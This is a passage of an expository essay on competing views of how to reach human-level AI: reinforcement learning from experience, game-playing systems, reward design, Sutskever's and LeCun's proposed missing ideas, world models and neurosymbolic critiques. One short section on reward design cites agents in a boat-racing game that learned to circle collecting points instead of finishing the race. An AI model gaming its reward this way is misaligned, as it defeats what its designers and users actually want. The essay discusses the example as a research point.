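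Their main evidence from recent systems was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. This is good evidence that experience can multiply a stock of human data a thousandfold, but weaker evidence that a system could do without human data.

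Results in mathematics since then support half of the argument. Language models pretrained on human text and then trained by RL on checkable rewards have proved previously unproved theorems. Experience took these systems beyond their human data, as Silver and Sutton predicted, but starting from that data did not prevent this. Sutton was still arguing in June 2026 that generative AI cannot evaluate its own outputs and is therefore incapable of real discovery, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. In mathematics, a proof checker can evaluate them. His argument is stronger where no such checker exists.

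Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in September 2025, replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that imitation is continuous with RL and complementary to it. The policy-gradient rule shows why. Let the action be the next token that a person actually wrote, and set the reward to 1 every time. The rule becomes

θ ← θ + α · 1 · (slope of log π(the person's token | the text so far) with respect to θ)

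which is exactly the update that pretraining makes. Pretraining is therefore a kind of RL in which each episode lasts one token, a person chooses every action, and every choice counts as right.

The formula also shows what Sutton thinks is missing, because the reward is 1 whatever happens next. If an engineer wrote that a bridge would hold, and it fell, the update for that sentence is the same as if the bridge had held. The model learns about the collapse only if somebody also wrote about it. People write down many consequences, which may be why imitation has gone much further than Sutton expected.

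### The record in games

Most of the evidence that an agent can learn from experience alone comes from games. The amounts of practice below are for the main results, and the last column lists what people gave each system in advance.

| System | What it achieved | Experience | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | Over 75% of a human tester's score on 29 of 49 Atari games | About 38 days of play per game | The score as reward; the joystick actions |
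| Agent57 (2020) | Beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games | Nearly 80 billion frames, about 42 years of play, for the hardest game | The score; a bonus for novelty |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Beat the AlphaGo that defeated Lee Sedol, 100 games to 0 | 4.9 million games against itself in three days | The rules, used as a perfect simulator; the symmetries of the board |
| AlphaZero (2018) | Beat a leading program at chess, at shogi (Japanese chess) and at Go | 44 million, 24 million and 140 million games | The rules, used as a perfect simulator |
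| MuZero (2020) | Matched AlphaZero and set records on Atari | Up to 20 billion frames, about 10 years, per Atari game | The real game to practice in; the legal moves; the score |
| AlphaStar (2019) | Ranked above 99.8% of players of StarCraft II, a war game | 44 days of training in a league of agents | 971,000 human replays; bonuses for following human strategies |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team battle game | About 45,000 years of play in ten months | Detailed rewards; 17 of the game's 100-plus characters; some scripted choices |

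DeepMind built all of these except OpenAI Five. DQN received only the screen and the score as input, and estimated how much reward would follow each joystick action. Like TD-Gammon, it corrected each estimate using the next one. This method works when points come often. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must climb, jump and fetch a key before scoring, DQN scored zero. Random play almost never reached the key, so DQN had almost no reward to learn from.

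Agent57 got around this with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Its network represented a family of policies, from cautious to very exploratory, and the agent learned which to use at each stage of training. It needed decades of simulated practice, while the human tester had about two hours. Engineering improvements in a later DeepMind agent, MEME, cut the experience needed by a factor of about 200.

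AlphaGo Zero learned Go from games it played against itself. Its network looked at a position and estimated the probability of each move and who would win. Before each move, the program used the network to explore 1,600 continuations, and this search usually found a better move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choice and the game's actual result, which improved later searches. Within 36 hours of starting from random play, it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. It played far better than a network trained on professional games, though it was worse at predicting professionals' moves. This is strong evidence that, at least in Go, imitating human players limited how well a program could play.

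AlphaZero applied nearly the same procedure to chess and shogi. MuZero then looked ahead without the rules, using a learned world model instead. The model predicted only what mattered for choosing a move, namely the reward, the likely next moves and the eventual outcome, and did not have to reproduce the board or the screen. MuZero still needed the real game for practice.

As games became messier, systems again relied more on human help. In StarCraft II, a player cannot see the whole map and makes thousands of decisions before the game ends. A version of AlphaStar that was trained only to imitate people ranked above 84% of human players, and the agents that DeepMind trained without human data did far worse than the full system. OpenAI Five used no human replays, but its developers wrote rewards for collecting gold, killing enemies and destroying towers, which gave it a good deal of knowledge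 about how to play Dota. These results support a narrower claim than the one Silver and Sutton make. Learning from scratch works very well when a program can simulate the world exactly and the result is clear.

### One method or one network

A system can be called general because one method learns many tasks or because one trained network performs them. AlphaZero was general in the first sense, with a separate network for each game. The chess network could not play Go, or even take a Go board as input. DQN used 49 networks and Agent57 used 57, one per game. A language model is general in the second sense, because one set of weights writes poems, fixes code and explains tax forms.

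Silver is betting on a general method of learning. According to Transformer, the same method might work for both chess and protein folding, though nobody expects chess tricks to help with folding a protein. Whether that would amount to human-level ability across domains depends on how long the learning takes. An employer would not call a system general if it needed 45,000 years of practice for each new job, but if it needed only an afternoon, it would hardly matter that its skills didn't carry over from one job to the next.

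Training one network on many tasks has proved harder than training a separate network for each. In 2018 DeepMind researchers led by Lasse Espeholt tested a training system called IMPALA on the 57 Atari games. With a separate network for each game, the median score was about 192% of the human benchmark. A single network trained on all 57, with the same number of frames per game, had a median of about 60%. The result shows that a method that learns many tasks separately won't necessarily learn them as well in one network. It doesn't show that the tasks must interfere with one another, because the network was small by present standards.

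Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model, put 604 tasks into one network, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It learned by imitating recorded behavior, much of it from specialist agents trained by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek later similarly trained one model to reproduce what its specialists did. In both cases reinforcement learning produced many of the skills and imitation combined them, so neither example clearly favors one method over the other.

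### Who writes the reward?

Most of life, unlike a game, does not come with a score. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a published reply to Silver and his co-authors, argues that a single number (a scalar) cannot represent everything an intelligent agent has to care about, and that each objective should have its own number.

Suppose a kitchen robot can work in three ways. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and the third scores 4 for both. If speed has a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w, the three totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so the third way never has the highest total, even though most households would want that balance.

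But the reward doesn't have to be the sum of the scores. If it is the smaller of the two, the totals are 0, 0 and 4, and the balanced robot wins. Silver and his co-authors had pointed out that a single reward can express many kinds of trade-off. So the example does not prove that a single number is inadequate, but it does show that somebody has to find the right formula. A robot trained on one formula may also need retraining when its owner's priorities change, while one that kept separate estimates for speed and safety could combine them differently.

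*Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2022) also raises a worry about the safety of systems that must respect human values, because a reward that leaves something out gives the agent no reason to protect it. The standard illustration comes from OpenAI's early days. According to Transformer, agents in a boat-racing game could earn points by hitting targets along the course, and they learned to drive in circles collecting points without finishing the race.

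As a partial answer, Silver and Sutton propose that a network compute the reward from signals in the environment, chosen according to what the user asked for. A request to get fitter might draw on heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user later reported being unhappy, training would adjust the reward, so that a bad goal could be corrected before it did much damage. They concede that this does not guarantee perfect alignment. The method also relies on quick feedback. A user can tell within weeks whether a fitness plan is working, but the results of a drug program or a school reform may take ten years to appear, and by then many other factors will have influenced them.

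### Where the experience would come from

OpenAI Five could play 45,000 years of Dota in ten months because computers can run thousands of copies of a game very fast. Collecting that much experience with physical robots in the same time would take about 54,000 of them running continuously, and no fast simulator exists for settings such as a hospital ward or a marriage. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their game-playing agents never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended reality, and that agents can't learn from physical experience faster than events happen in the physical world.

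Silver and Sutton each started a company in the past year, and the two companies deal with this problem in opposite ways.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest first round of venture funding ever in Europe (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*). It plans to build a "superlearner" that starts out knowing nothing. Sequoia Capital, an investor, promises "No pre-training. No imitation." in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Silver wants to use simple rewards in simulated worlds, without small hints along the way to the goal, and expects complicated behavior to follow. Espeholt, who built IMPALA, is in charge of computing. Wojciech Czarnecki, who worked on AlphaStar and on agents that learned to play capture the flag in teams, runs the science team.

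That background matters because other agents can make a simple world hard. The rules of Go fit on a page, but an agent can always learn more from an opponent that keeps improving. The same reasoning led Christiano to think that a simulated evolution might not need a detailed model of nature. The argument probably doesn't extend to chemistry, because competition between agents can't reveal a compound's melting point if the simulator gets it wrong.

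Sutton thinks simulation is the wrong approach altogether. In July 2026 he founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" because they think the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator. Their agent would learn from real experience throughout its life. DQN stored and replayed past experience, whereas Oak's agent is meant to learn one step at a time without stored data, according to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. Oak aims to build, in five to ten years, a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

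Sutton's abstract for *The Oak Architecture* outlines an agent in which every part keeps learning and each weight has its own step size, which the agent also learns. The agent builds its own abstractions. A household robot might first construct a feature, such as "the door is open", and set itself the task of making it true. It would then learn how to open doors, learn to predict what happens afterward, and use those predictions in its plans. This would let it plan a trip to the garden without planning each movement of its wrist. The design avoids the need for a simulator only if the agent can learn from roughly a human amount of experience, and none of the systems in the table came close to that.

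Silver and Sutton now also disagree about deep learning itself. In 2025 they wrote together that "today's technology, with appropriately chosen algorithms", was a strong enough foundation for their program. The Decoder reports that Sutton now calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and says they need "fundamentally new ideas". Silver is therefore defending a form of the middle version of the claim, without the human data, while Sutton has moved to something like the weakest version. In an August 2026 interview for Sequoia Capital's *Training Data*, Sutton called language models an unanticipated scientific breakthrough, but put them at roughly a quarter of intelligence. That number can't be checked against any scale, and is best read as a judgment that learning on the job, world models and planning make up most of the rest.

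### Breadth came from human data

All the systems that became broad between 2023 and 2026 began by pretraining on human data, which is the hardest fact to reconcile with this view. Silver and Sutton don't dispute it. They write that human data gave agents a wide range of abilities that game-playing systems never had, and that the field then largely dropped learning from experience. They regret that systems lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves as a result.

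Silver replies by pointing to the history of Go. The original AlphaGo learned from human games, and two years of work on it produced a champion. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and was stronger. He now makes the same argument about reasoning in human language, which he regards as a limit rather than a foundation. Go is a good precedent for subjects in which the rules determine what is worth knowing, and mathematics may be one. But an agent alone in a simulated world could not learn French there, though it might invent a language of its own, and it could not learn from physics experiments what a court will accept as evidence. Most jobs require knowledge of this kind.

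Silver and Sutton allow for this. They note that a dog learns entirely from experience, but people are part of its experience. An agent could likewise learn French by talking to French speakers and seeing what got results. It would need a great many conversations, though, if it learned at anything like the rate of the agents in the table. Reading what millions of French speakers have already written is much easier and is compatible with the reward hypothesis.

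In October 2026 Silver forecast strong evidence for his approach within a year and superintelligence within three years, according to Sequoia Capital. The evidence would be much stronger if a single agent, given no human data, learned a range of skills that nobody had built into its simulator and then used them outside it. Another superhuman game player would add little, because AlphaZero already showed that the approach can produce one.

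## The view that deep learning still lacks one or two ideas

Some prominent researchers expect deep learning to supply most of a human-level system but think it may lack something specific. Their view falls between that of people who think current methods are enough and that of Sutton, who now wants fundamentally new ones. Ilya Sutskever thinks current systems lack the ability to generalize as well as people do. Yann LeCun thinks they lack a world model that predicts in an abstract space instead of predicting words or pixels. Demis Hassabis thinks there is a roughly even chance that the field still needs one or two big ideas.

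### Sutskever: models generalize worse than people

Sutskever worked on the network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, then co-founded OpenAI and became its chief scientist. He now runs Safe Superintelligence, a company that raised $3 billion to do research before it sells anything. He made his case in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

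Sutskever began by asking why models pass very hard tests and then make elementary mistakes. For example, a coding model fixes one bug and introduces another, and when the user complains about the new bug, it brings back the old one. He suspects this happens because company teams take inspiration from public benchmarks when they build RL environments, and models then generalize poorly from what they practiced. If models generalized well, the choice of environments would hardly matter.

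Sutskever compared the models to students who take up competitive programming. One student practices for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. Another practices for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. The models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

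The comparison leaves out what the talented student did before those 100 hours, and Sutskever could say only that such people have "it". Patel suggested that pretraining might be another 10,000 hours of practice that the model gets without dedicated training. Sutskever replied that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model sees in pretraining and knows much less, but knows it more deeply.

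Sutskever accepts that evolution probably explains the difference for sight and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because a five-year-old already recognizes cars well. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. People still learn them reliably from few examples, so he suspects that people have a better learning method.

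That inference is weaker than it looks. People invented mathematical notation and programming languages for other people to learn, and dropped many versions that proved too confusing, so these subjects may suit human brains. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, makes a related point in Transformer, suggesting that people may be better only at learning things that matter in the human world.

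Sutskever also thinks current RL wastes experience. A model may take hundreds of thousands of steps to reach a solution, and in what he calls naive RL it learns nothing until a grader scores the result. That score then applies equally to every step. Suppose a model spends 1,000 steps on a hopeless approach to a proof, then switches to another and succeeds. The reward makes the 1,000 wasted steps more likely too. A value function could prevent this. If it estimated the chance of success at 0.6 when the model chose the approach and at 0.1 a thousand steps later, the drop of 0.5 would immediately count against that choice. TD-Gammon learned from changes in its estimates in a similar way.

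Patel objected that DeepSeek's researchers had found such estimates hard to learn for long reasoning, where a wrong idea often comes before a right one. Sutskever replied that this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". But he conceded that a system without a value function can do anything that a system with one can, only more slowly. By his account, then, the value function is a refinement that saves computation, and the missing idea is whatever makes people generalize well. He says he has views about what that is but can't discuss them freely, so nobody outside his company can assess them.

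His best-known claim is that the years from 2020 to 2025 were the age of scaling, and that the field has now returned to an age of research. He says a model 100 times larger would be different, but he doesn't believe it would transform everything. For comparison, GPT-4 used roughly 70 times as much computation as GPT-3, and that step changed what people used language models for.

In the interview, Sutskever predicted that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". Days later, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements and progress would not stall, but "something important" would still be missing. The clarified claim is easier to defend but harder to test, because no amount of improvement would contradict it.

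Contrary to the original prediction, current methods have not petered out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath, and language models proved new theorems. Sutskever could answer that a student with millions of hours of mathematical practice might do the same. Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 is harder for him to explain, because that test puts agents in unfamiliar environments without instructions, where practice on known problems should help much less.

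Other evidence from 2026 fits his argument. In September John Schulman was still describing a cycle in which a new model amazes people, then feels dumb a month later. According to Constantin (2026, *Stanford AI100 report*), Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence concluded in November that AI's economic effect did not yet show up in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. That matches Sutskever's remark that the models' economic impact lags far behind their test results, though slow adoption by companies could also explain the gap.

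Nobody has tested the hundredfold claim by itself. Developers changed the size of their models, their data and their RL environments at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the gains of 2026 what scale alone would have done. Measurements of how well skills trained by reward carry over to other tasks are much more direct evidence about his argument.

### LeCun: predict a summary, not every detail

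LeCun left Meta in 2025 and started AMI Labs, which has raised more than $1 billion. He thinks that much of the detail current systems predict, such as the next token for a language model or pixels for a video generator, is useless for deciding what to do.

Suppose a video shows a ball rolling past a tree. The leaves cover 1,000 pixels, each of which turns black (0) or white (1) at random, and the ball covers 10. The best prediction for a leaf pixel is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25, so the leaves add 250 to the total error. Getting the ball completely wrong adds only 10. Purely random leaves would do little harm, because training cannot reduce their error. Partly predictable detail, such as a swaying branch, is a bigger problem because a network can keep lowering its error by devoting more capacity to it, even though only the ball matters.

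The argument is weaker for text, because a language model can assign a probability to every possible next token and so represent its uncertainty exactly. A video has too many possible next frames to list.

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarizes an input. The video version, V-JEPA, learns like this:

1. The training program cuts a video clip into small blocks and hides most of them.
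2. An encoder network, E, turns the visible blocks into embeddings.
3. A predictor network, P, receives those embeddings and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the embeddings of the hidden blocks.
4. A second encoder, Ē, sees the whole clip and computes the embeddings that P should have predicted.
5. Gradient descent adjusts E and P to reduce the difference between the two.

In symbols, the error is the average over the hidden blocks of

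| P(E(visible blocks), positions) − Ē(whole clip) |

If both encoders produced zeros for every input, the error would be zero but the system would have learned nothing. To prevent this, gradient descent doesn't update Ē. Instead, after each step, the program sets Ē's weights to a blend such as 99.9% of their old values and 0.1% of E's, so Ē slowly follows E. This usually works, though the error formula doesn't guarantee it.

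Because the system learns its own summaries, it can leave out unpredictable details such as the movement of leaves, but it might also leave out something important. A warning light that comes on without notice is as unpredictable as a leaf, and the error does not give the light more weight.

Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta tested the idea on robots in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They pretrained an encoder on more than a million hours of video, froze it, and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. The predictor estimates the next embedding from the current one and a movement of the arm.

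To use it, a person gives the robot a picture of the goal. The system samples 800 possible movements, predicts the result of each, and keeps those whose predicted embeddings are closest to the embedding of the goal picture. It samples again around the best ones and repeats this ten times, then makes the best movement and looks again. Choosing each movement took about 16 seconds.

The researchers tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that had not supplied any of the training data. The system picked up a cup and put it down elsewhere in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, an existing robot model, managed 15% and 10%. For these tasks, people also gave the system pictures of two intermediate stages. When it had to grasp an object with only one goal picture, it succeeded 65% of the time with the cup and 25% with the box.

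The comparison most relevant to LeCun's argument was with Cosmos, a model that generates video. The researchers adapted it to the same robot recordings and used it to plan in the same way. It took about four minutes to plan each movement and never completed a pick-and-place task. This is good evidence that planning with summaries is faster than planning with pixels, at least for these short tasks. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the plans, because Cosmos was too slow to consider as many movements. A practical weakness of V-JEPA 2 was that the researchers had to try several camera positions to find one that worked.

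These results also complicate the common claim, made in a report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), that passively watching video doesn't teach an agent how to act. V-JEPA 2 did need recordings of actions, but it learned mostly from watching, with about 16,000 hours of ordinary video for each hour of those recordings.

World models may need scaling as much as language models did. Oliver Cameron, who runs the startup Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that today's general world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2. A leap like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would take far more data, and some startups now pay people to record their household chores with head-mounted cameras.

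### Do sequence predictors build world models by themselves?

If ordinary next-token training already produces world models, LeCun's architecture may be unnecessary. The best-known evidence that such training can produce them comes from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games, without showing it the board or the rules. Only about one in 10,000 of the trained model's predicted moves was illegal.

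The researchers then trained a small separate network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. It misread 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% when the model was untrained. Because the probe might have been computing the board itself, they also edited the activity to represent a disc as the other color. The model's predicted moves changed to ones that would be legal on the altered board, so the model had an internal board and used it to predict moves.

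Keyon Vafa and colleagues reached a less encouraging result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York, and nearly 100% of the turns the models predicted were valid. They then checked whether the models had a coherent map. A model should allow the same next turns after two routes that end at the same corner, and it should distinguish between routes that end at different corners. The models often failed these checks, and the map the researchers reconstructed from their predictions contained streets that don't exist, some running over others. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets and forced detours, the share of valid routes dropped from nearly 100% to 67%.

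The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello models, and found a coherent board in the one trained on random legal games but not in the one trained on championship games. Similarly, models trained on random taxi journeys had better maps than models trained only on efficient ones, though none had a fully coherent map. Expert players and taxi drivers encounter a narrow set of situations, so a model can predict their choices well by using shortcuts. Gwern Branwen's explanation of why networks generalize also suggests that varied data make shortcuts harder to rely on.

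So next-token prediction can produce a world model, but accurate prediction doesn't prove that a system has one. All these models were small and learned from a single kind of sequence, so they provide little evidence about how coherent the world models of current frontier systems are. JEPA has the same problem, because a system could predict its own summaries accurately and still have an incoherent world model.

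### Hassabis: even odds on one or two big ideas

Hassabis has named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency as weaknesses of current systems, but he has not committed to a particular missing idea. His proposed test of AGI is whether a system trained only on what was known in 1911 could derive general relativity, which would require a high degree of originality.

No single outcome can prove his 50% forecast wrong, because he considered it equally likely that existing techniques will be enough and that they won't. The forecast is still useful for deciding how to spend money, and it fits his decision to put about half of Google DeepMind's effort into scaling.

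The claim that deep learning lacks one or two ideas is stronger than it sounds, because it rules out a long list of missing ideas. Attention and RL-trained chain-of-thought are probably the best candidates for big ideas from the past decade or so, and the first reasoning models came about seven years after the 2017 transformer. At that rate, one or two more ideas would take roughly 7 to 14 years. Sutskever forecast that a system that learns as well as a person would take 5 to 20 years.

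Two data points are too few to establish a trend, and several things could speed up the search. Sutskever pointed out that testing a new idea doesn't require the largest computers. The 2012 image network was trained on two graphics processors, and no experiment in the 2017 transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that people recognized the transformer's importance only as it kept working at larger scales. If he is right, someone may already have published the missing idea without being able to show that it matters.

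Current systems might also find the missing idea. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as betting on a new architecture that would be as big a gain as the transformer was, and as suggesting that researchers use AI to help look for it. Marcus's title, *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, goes further than the quotation. Altman said he expects a better architecture to exist, but he could still think the present one would eventually be good enough. If a language model did discover its own successor, current methods could lead to a human-level system even if they could not reach that level directly.

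### What would count against each version

People who think scale and refinements are enough can reply to all three men that JEPA, value functions and the machine-learning principle Sutskever has in mind could all count as refinements, and that other ingredients might emerge from training, as a representation of the Othello board did. Either side can relabel almost any success as support for its view, so it is more useful to ask which results each man should not expect to see if he is right.

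If Sutskever is right, we should not expect a larger model built with 2025 methods to learn an unfamiliar profession from about as much instruction as a capable person needs. If one did, his argument would be wrong. If companies kept adding RL environments for years and models improved mainly on tasks like those in the environments, that would be evidence against his opponents' view.

LeCun's position would be weaker if models that predict tokens became as good as JEPA systems at planning physical actions in unfamiliar places. General-purpose language models can already control robots to some extent, which is mild evidence against it. His literal claim, that scaling alone will not be enough, is much harder to refute.

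Hassabis's odds would look wrong if the field adopted three or four ideas as important as attention and large gaps still remained. That test would be meaningful only if he said in advance how important an idea must be to count as big.

### What researchers think

Critics of scaling most often cite a survey from the same AAAI report, in which 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Fortune (2025) presented the result as showing that most academics in the field side with LeCun.

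The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and about 55% (roughly 260 people) answered those on reasoning and 31% (roughly 150) those on embodied AI. The 76% may therefore be based on answers from far fewer than 475 people, and those who chose the AGI questions may have had stronger opinions than the rest.

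The survey question's wording matters more than its sample. Someone who expects scale plus a few refinements to work could honestly answer that scaling current approaches is unlikely to. The result is therefore evidence of skepticism that scale alone is enough, but much weaker evidence of skepticism about scale plus refinements. It is not evidence about whether JEPA is the right alternative. The report came out in March 2025, when reasoning models were only a few months old. According to The Decoder, the gaps its panel identified included long-term planning, continual learning, memory of specific events and causal reasoning.

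Cybernews, a technology publication, later put a better question to 103 researchers who had published or contributed to AI papers between October 1 and 9, 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said that current methods are enough and 26.2% said that they might be. Even if the sample were random, the first figure would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so this is close to an even split between those who said a breakthrough is needed and those who said current methods are or might be enough.

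Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Of the same respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, but only 19.4% said that current methods are enough to build it. At least a few must therefore think that AGI exists without being sure that existing methods can produce it.

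A 12-person panel, rather than a survey, produced the Stanford study published in November 2026. Constantin reports that the panel thinks scaling is running short of new high-quality data and that computation for frontier models costs too much. It expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for reasoning to drive the next phase, all of which would count as refinements. The panel isn't fully independent of the AAAI report, because its chair, Michael Wooldridge, also sat on the AAAI panel.

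Researchers' opinions also change quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that between 2022 and 2023, the median date for high-level machine intelligence in a large survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. It adds that people with similar training at the same organization often reach very different conclusions, even with the same definitions and information.

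## The view that simple units need symbols or built-in knowledge

Sutskever and LeCun want to keep deep learning but change how networks learn. Many cognitive scientists make the more basic objection that a network of simple units starts with too little built in. People come to a new task already knowing that objects are solid and that other people want things, and they can apply a rule to cases unlike any they have seen. Some researchers would build such knowledge into networks, or at least a structure that makes it easy to learn. Others would combine networks with explicit rules or programs that manipulate symbols, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. A symbol is a mark, like the x in algebra, that rules can manipulate whatever it stands for.

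The view that a human-level machine must use symbols doesn't imply that people must build them in. This distinction matters more now than it did ten years ago, because networks trained in the ordinary way have begun to use symbols a great deal.

### Learning a game in fifteen minutes

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that people learn quickly because of abilities that the deep networks of the time lacked. Babies have an intuitive physics, which leads them to expect objects to be solid and to go on existing, and an intuitive psychology, which leads them to treat other people as having goals and beliefs. Children and adults then build causal models, which let them explain events as well as predict them. They also make new concepts by combining familiar parts, an ability called compositionality.

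Handwriting shows why combining parts helps. A standard dataset for teaching networks to read digits has 6,000 images of each digit, but a person who sees an unfamiliar letter once can recognize it in other people's writing, draw it, break it into strokes and invent similar letters. Lake and Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the paper, had helped write a program that represented each letter as a sequence of pen strokes and the relations between them, so it could learn from very few examples. They admitted that the program represented far fewer kinds of relation between strokes than people know.

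The best-known example in "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" is the Atari game *Frostbite*. The player hops between moving ice floes to collect pieces of an igloo, avoids bears and geese, and has to get inside before time runs out. DQN trained for about 924 hours and scored less than 10% as well as the professional gamer who set the human benchmark after about two hours of practice. An improved version later reached 83% of the gamer's score, but after its first two hours it was below 3.5%, hardly better than pressing buttons at random. Ullman and Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the paper, watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then beat the gamer's average within 20 minutes of practice. Two motivated researchers are a small sample, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters.

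*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* also considers what happens when the goal changes. A person who knows *Frostbite* can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by only a few points to avoid embarrassing them. DQN would have needed retraining for each new goal, because it had learned little beyond which actions lead to points.

A reviewer objected that comparing DQN with a human player was unfair, since the human brought years of other experience and DQN started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said their point was that people never start from scratch, so a machine that is supposed to learn like a person shouldn't either. They took no position on whether the prior knowledge had to be innate, learned or both.

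Later agents needed much less practice. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, which, like MuZero, learned a world model and planned with it. With two hours of play per game, its median score across 26 Atari games was 109% of the human benchmark. The 500-fold gap in practice had therefore disappeared on a typical game, but on *Frostbite* itself EfficientZero's score was less than a tenth of the human's.

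Outside games, machines can still appear to need far more practice than people. Transformer compares the 50 supervised hours Florida requires of learner drivers with the more than 200 million miles, plus billions of simulated ones, that Waymo's driving system has covered. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the ratio is over 100,000 to one before counting the simulation. This exaggerates the gap, since many of those miles were ordinary taxi service rather than practice, and Waymo wants its cars to be much safer than a new driver. Still, only a very large correction would close the gap.

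Pretraining changed the comparison more than any improvement in RL did. Before a language model plays a new game, it has already been trained on text about games, physics and people's motives, and it can be given its goal in a sentence. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of that test's levels. So Lake and his co-authors were right that prior knowledge was the key to fast learning, but developers supplied it by training on a vast amount of text, without building in a module for physics or psychology. A critic can still object that the model needs too much practice if its training text is counted, since that is far more than any person reads.

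### Marcus: rules that cover every case

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that networks do well on cases similar to their training examples but fail on cases that differ from them. In one of his early examples, a network learns to copy binary numbers but trains only on even ones, such as 0110 and 1010, which end in 0. When it is then given 0111, the network answers 0110, whereas most people shown the same examples would answer 0111.

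This happens because the slope for a weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies, as in the single unit worked through earlier. Here the last input is 0 in every training example, so the slope for every weight attached to it is 0 and training never changes those weights. The symbolic rule "the output is x" avoids this problem because x can stand for any number.

But the failure depends on how the designer arranges the network. A network that applies one small set of weights to each digit in turn will copy the fourth digit once it has learned to copy the first three. Attention reuses its weights across positions in a similar way. So Marcus had found a real weakness, and designers reduced it by building in the assumption that the same operation applies everywhere. That assumption is a modest piece of built-in knowledge, and also a refinement of the kind the middle version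 of the claim allows.

Marcus now relies more on problems that can be made longer. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 for three disks, 15 for four and 1,023 for ten. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that reasoning models solved small versions and failed on larger ones. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus adds a result from Tufts University on robot models that turn images and instructions into movements. On a three-block version, the best of these models succeeded 34% of the time, while a hybrid of a network and a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time. With four blocks, which none of the systems had trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the robot models never finished.

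Accumulated mistakes explain some of this. If a system that finishes 7 moves 34% of the time is equally likely to make a mistake at each move, it gets each one right about 86% of the time and would finish 15 moves only about 10% of the time. The actual score of zero is worse, but not hugely worse. By the same arithmetic, the hybrid should have scored 90% with four blocks, so it also did worse than accumulated mistakes would predict. The Tufts result is good evidence that a planner helps when a puzzle has exact rules, but weaker evidence that the robot models had learned nothing about the rule.

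Collecting failures has not settled much. Before GPT-4 was released, Marcus offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis could find many reasoning failures in it within a day. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* recounts that Alexander declined because he expected Marcus to win. Alexander claimed instead that the next update would usually fix the particular problems on people's lists. Both men turned out to be right, and both could remain right for years, since an update can fix the listed problems and still leave others to find.

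### Chollet: skill is not intelligence

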